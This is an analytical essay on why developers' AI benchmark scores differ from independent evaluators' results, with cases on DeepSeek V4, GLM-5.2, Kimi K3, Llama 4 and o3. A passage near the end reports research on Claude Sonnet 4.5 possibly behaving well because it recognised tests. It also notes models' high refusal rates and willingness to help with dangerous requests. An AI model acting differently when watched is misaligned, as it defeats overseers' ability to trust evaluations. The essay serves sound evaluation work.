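CAISI's results and DeepSeek's own differ on how V4 compares with American models. CAISI reads DeepSeek's published scores as putting V4 level with models released about two months earlier, but its own tests put V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), however, states that V4 trails the leading models by roughly three to six months.

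CAISI ran nine tests on V4 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two-month-old models.

| Test | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74 | 79 | −5 |
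| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | −17 |

V4 holds its own on the first six tests and falls well behind on the last three, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report.

To get from these scores to a lag in months, CAISI uses *item response theory*, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

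probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's rescaled version of θ, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 scores 999 and V4 scores 800, so Opus's odds of solving a task are about 3.1 times V4's. If Opus has an even chance of solving a task, V4 should solve it 24% of the time.

That prediction is wrong for maths, where V4 did slightly better than Opus. A single ability number can't describe a model that is good at maths and poor at hacking, so the overall figure depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weights five subjects equally, though a buyer who wanted a maths tutor would not. Hacking and abstract puzzles have one test each, and PortBench counts for half of software engineering, so the three bad results carry about half the total weight across V4's nine tests.

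In the AI newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) also trace the gap to those three tests. They point out that CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses the same kind of statistics on other tests, puts the best open models three to seven months behind. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones, but Lambert thinks the closed models' lead is larger than that.

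ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes the gap as feeling larger than DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a fellow at the council judged V4 uncompetitive with the American leaders. These are impressions from people who follow the industry, so they can't establish whether the gap is six months or eight.

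### Choosing what to report

A developer can mislead people by publishing only its good scores, even if they are accurate. DeepSeek may have done this by leaving out ARC-AGI-2, which it could presumably have run. It could not have run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. DeepSeek also hadn't reported FrontierScience, on which V4 did well, so not every omission made the model look better.

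CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. The original selection of tests may still have been unfair.

Developers sometimes publish no results to compare with an independent evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the developer's claims beside CAISI's own findings on each subject, and it records that Z.ai, another Chinese company, published no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

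Z.ai did publish scores on two hacking tests for its next model, GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI's report may have influenced that decision, or Z.ai may have had better scores to show.

An older case involves LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good and chance moved each score by about ten points, the highest score would still have been about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's operators disputed parts of the paper, but picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate performance on any noisy test.

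### Testing a different version

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena with an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When the site later added the version released for download, that version ranked around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers thought the ranking applied to the released model. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as the site expected, and changed its rules.

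DeepSeek's V4 Pro could easily cause the same confusion. CAISI tested the April preview, and DeepSeek brought out a new release under almost the same name in August. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a hosting company's page for the model, shows the score rising between the two releases from 12.8 to 62.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, and from 52.7 to 83.3 on CyberGym, a hacking test. Anybody who compared DeepSeek's August scores with CAISI's May report would find a large gap, even though neither side had done anything wrong. CAISI's figure of eight months is also a poor guide to the V4 Pro on offer today.

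### Stronger and weaker set-ups

Developers and CAISI have both tested many models on SWE-bench Verified, so comparing their results can show whether CAISI's scores are low in general or only for Chinese models. The developers' scores in the table come from their launch material. CAISI's 2025 scores (the first three rows) come from its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

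| Model | Developer's score (%) | CAISI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 63.0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 56.2 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 74 | 7 |

CAISI's scores are lower than the developers' own in every comparison, including those for American models. CAISI says this is probably because its instructions, software and computing limits differ from other evaluators'. It tested DeepSeek's V4 with a simple general-purpose agent and a fixed budget, whereas DeepSeek used its own framework.

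The gaps vary a lot, however. Brand and Lambert argue that a simple set-up like CAISI's underrates models that developers trained to work inside particular coding tools, and that a fair comparison would give each model the tools and prompts that suit it best. CAISI used the same agent and budget for every model so that the scores would be comparable. Both approaches are reasonable. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how each product performs at its best, while a researcher comparing the underlying models may prefer identical conditions. Five models are too few to show whether CAISI's set-up disadvantages Chinese models more than others.

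The wording of a prompt alone can change a score by several points. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it ran the maths tests with a prompt that Z.ai had written, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

The same official testers don't always get the same score for the same model. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. Two weeks later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same test, without explaining the change. If a developer had published the higher figure and CAISI the lower, someone would probably have accused the developer of exaggerating.

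The best-known dispute of this kind concerns OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, tried the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had given the model more computing time, the released o3 was a different version tuned for everyday use, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch's, which got much less attention. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap each difference accounts for.

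### Contamination

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. When this came out, people suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on them. OpenAI denied it, and the other differences are large enough to explain the gap on their own. But to remove the doubt, Epoch then needed a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. It could have avoided this by keeping the problems to itself from the start.

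V4's results don't establish whether the model had learned the answers to public tests. It did well on public tests and badly on PortBench and the private part of ARC-AGI-2, which fits that explanation. But it also did badly on the hacking test, whose challenges come from a public site. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 also test different skills from a science quiz, and V4 may just be worse at them. To find out, CAISI would have to write new questions that match an old public set, as researchers did for the GSM8k arithmetic problems.

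GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use a similar number of tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and Opus 4.8 at 87.1%. On PortBench, which GLM-5.2 couldn't have been trained on, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. Contamination could partly explain why the gap was wider on PortBench, but two tests aren't enough to establish this. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for coding.

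### Disagreeing about what counts as a failure

Tests of hacking ability can rate the same model differently because they measure different skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, appears to be one of the best models at hacking in the table on FriendliAI's page, with 80.0 on CyberGym against 78.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. In a joint test, the British and American institutes found it significantly below the leading models. CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, for example by making a program crash. ExploitBench also gives credit for going further, up to running the attacker's own code on the target. K3 never reached that last stage in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

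Epic, a large American hospital software company, sold a model that warned doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63. At a typical alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition.

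Much of this gap comes from how each side defined the onset of sepsis. Epic's definition relied partly on billing records and on doctors' decisions to treat, so the model could get credit for a warning that came after a doctor had already spotted the problem. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria for the onset and counted only predictions made before it. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients first. That is a fair point about how to use the product, but a warning that arrives after the doctor has acted isn't much use, and I expect most patients would prefer the outside researchers' definition.

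OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar disagreement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them and got far more wrong. A tester who counts only false answers would prefer Claude, but might not if unhelpful answers also counted. Anthropic found that, with some outer safeguards switched off, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with dangerous requests. Both companies had a reason to find fault with a competitor, although both also published unflattering results about themselves.

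### When outsiders agreed, and when the developer knew more

Independent evaluators have also confirmed developers' claims. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as a major advance in hacking ability and restricted access to it, which some people took for marketing. The AI Security Institute then tested the model and found that it "represents a step up over previous frontier models", according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A later version completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete the other, which it did in three of ten. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was better than its predecessors, but they don't show what it could do against a well-defended organisation such as a bank, because the simulated networks have no human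 defenders.

In other cases, the developer has found things that outsiders could not have, such as the intrusions Anthropic discovered in its own test records.

A developer can also look inside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo Research tested it from outside and found little deception, but couldn't rule out that the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Apollo lacked the access to run this experiment, which showed that its concern was justified.

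For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own replay of old coding tasks was reassuring, but AISI's hacking exercise was not. The results can both be right, because the replay covered ordinary work and the exercise involved an unusual temptation. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought better of Astra than the two results together justify.

### The government tester's own interests

CAISI doesn't profit when a model passes, but it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's duties, which include evaluating "adversary SI systems" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that "SI" is used because a September order told agencies to stop writing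 "AI". When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST's press release quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

The angriest criticism of that report came from Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He called it industrial policy dressed up as science. His main complaints were that:

- the report blurred the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China with the much smaller risk of running the model on one's own computer;
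- it used private tests that nobody else could repeat;
- it didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models;
- it looked for Chinese political bias and not for American bias.

Hartford makes uncensored open models, so he isn't neutral either. His first complaint is a good one, because a buyer needs to know which risks go away when it runs the model itself. The third is overstated, because CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The last is also good, because CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English) but had no matching test for U.S. government talking points.

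CAISI doesn't appear to have answered Hartford directly, but its later reports address some of his complaints. For V4 and GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the models on servers it controlled, published its settings and repeated some of the developers' own scores. It also reported results that an office trying to discredit Chinese models would have left out. V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven tests, whereas the 2025 report had found DeepSeek more expensive. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. PortBench is still private, as a sealed test has to be, but CAISI could publish old tasks as it replaces them.

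Britain's AISI got results similar to CAISI's for GLM-5.2. Both found it about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and AISI put it four to seven months behind the leaders. AISI thinks this gap has narrowed since 2025, while Brand and Lambert think CAISI's chart for all subjects shows a widening one. Britain has no leading developer to protect, so its agreement lends CAISI's results some support. But the two institutes work closely together and published the Kimi K3 results jointly, so a tester from a country outside the alliance would be a stronger check.

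Political control of CAISI has also tightened. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the office around April, which would have been around the time CAISI was testing V4. No public evidence suggests that the officials changed a result.

Selective publication may be the bigger risk. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, but it still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. These reports use American models as the baseline, mostly with favorable scores, and CAISI generally tells American developers privately about the faults it finds in their models. Readers could conclude that only Chinese developers exaggerate, although nobody has published the same kind of report on both countries' models.

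### What the cases can prove

These cases show that a developer's score can differ greatly from an outsider's, and why. They can't show how often this happens, because disputes make news more often than confirmations. Suppose outsiders check 100 claims and find ten inflated. If all ten become public but only nine of the 90 confirmations do, readers will conclude that developers exaggerate about half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

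The bias could also run the other way, because a company that expects a poor result can refuse access or forbid publication. Open-weight models are over-represented in published results because their developers can't stop anyone from testing them.

Nobody appears to have published a study that separates the effect of government-set criteria from the effect of independence. In nearly all the cases here, the tester, the questions and the settings changed together. The Gujarat experiment changed who appointed and paid the auditors but did not change the legal pollution limits, so it is evidence only about independence.

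A study that did separate them would need four results for each system.

| | Developer's questions | Government's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | A | B |
| Independent evaluator runs the test | C | D |

Comparing a developer's results on its own test with an outside evaluator's results on the same test shows what changes when an outsider runs it. Comparing the evaluator's results on that test with its results on the government's questions shows what changes when the government picks the questions. The developer's own results on the government's questions are harder to get because the developer would see the questions, so the government would have to use a set that it was about to retire. A study making all these comparisons would also need a few dozen systems. The evaluator would have to use the developer's settings throughout, because otherwise a difference in elicitation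 would look like an effect of independence.

V4 gives a rough idea of three of the four. On the questions DeepSeek chose, changing the tester made no difference to the GPQA-Diamond score and lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points, probably because of the set-up. Changing the questions had a much larger effect, moving V4 from about two months behind to eight. This suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the choice of tester. But this is only one model, and DeepSeek knew when it published its scores that anyone could download V4 and check them. Independence may well matter more when a developer keeps its model on its own servers, because inaccurate scores are less likely to be caught.
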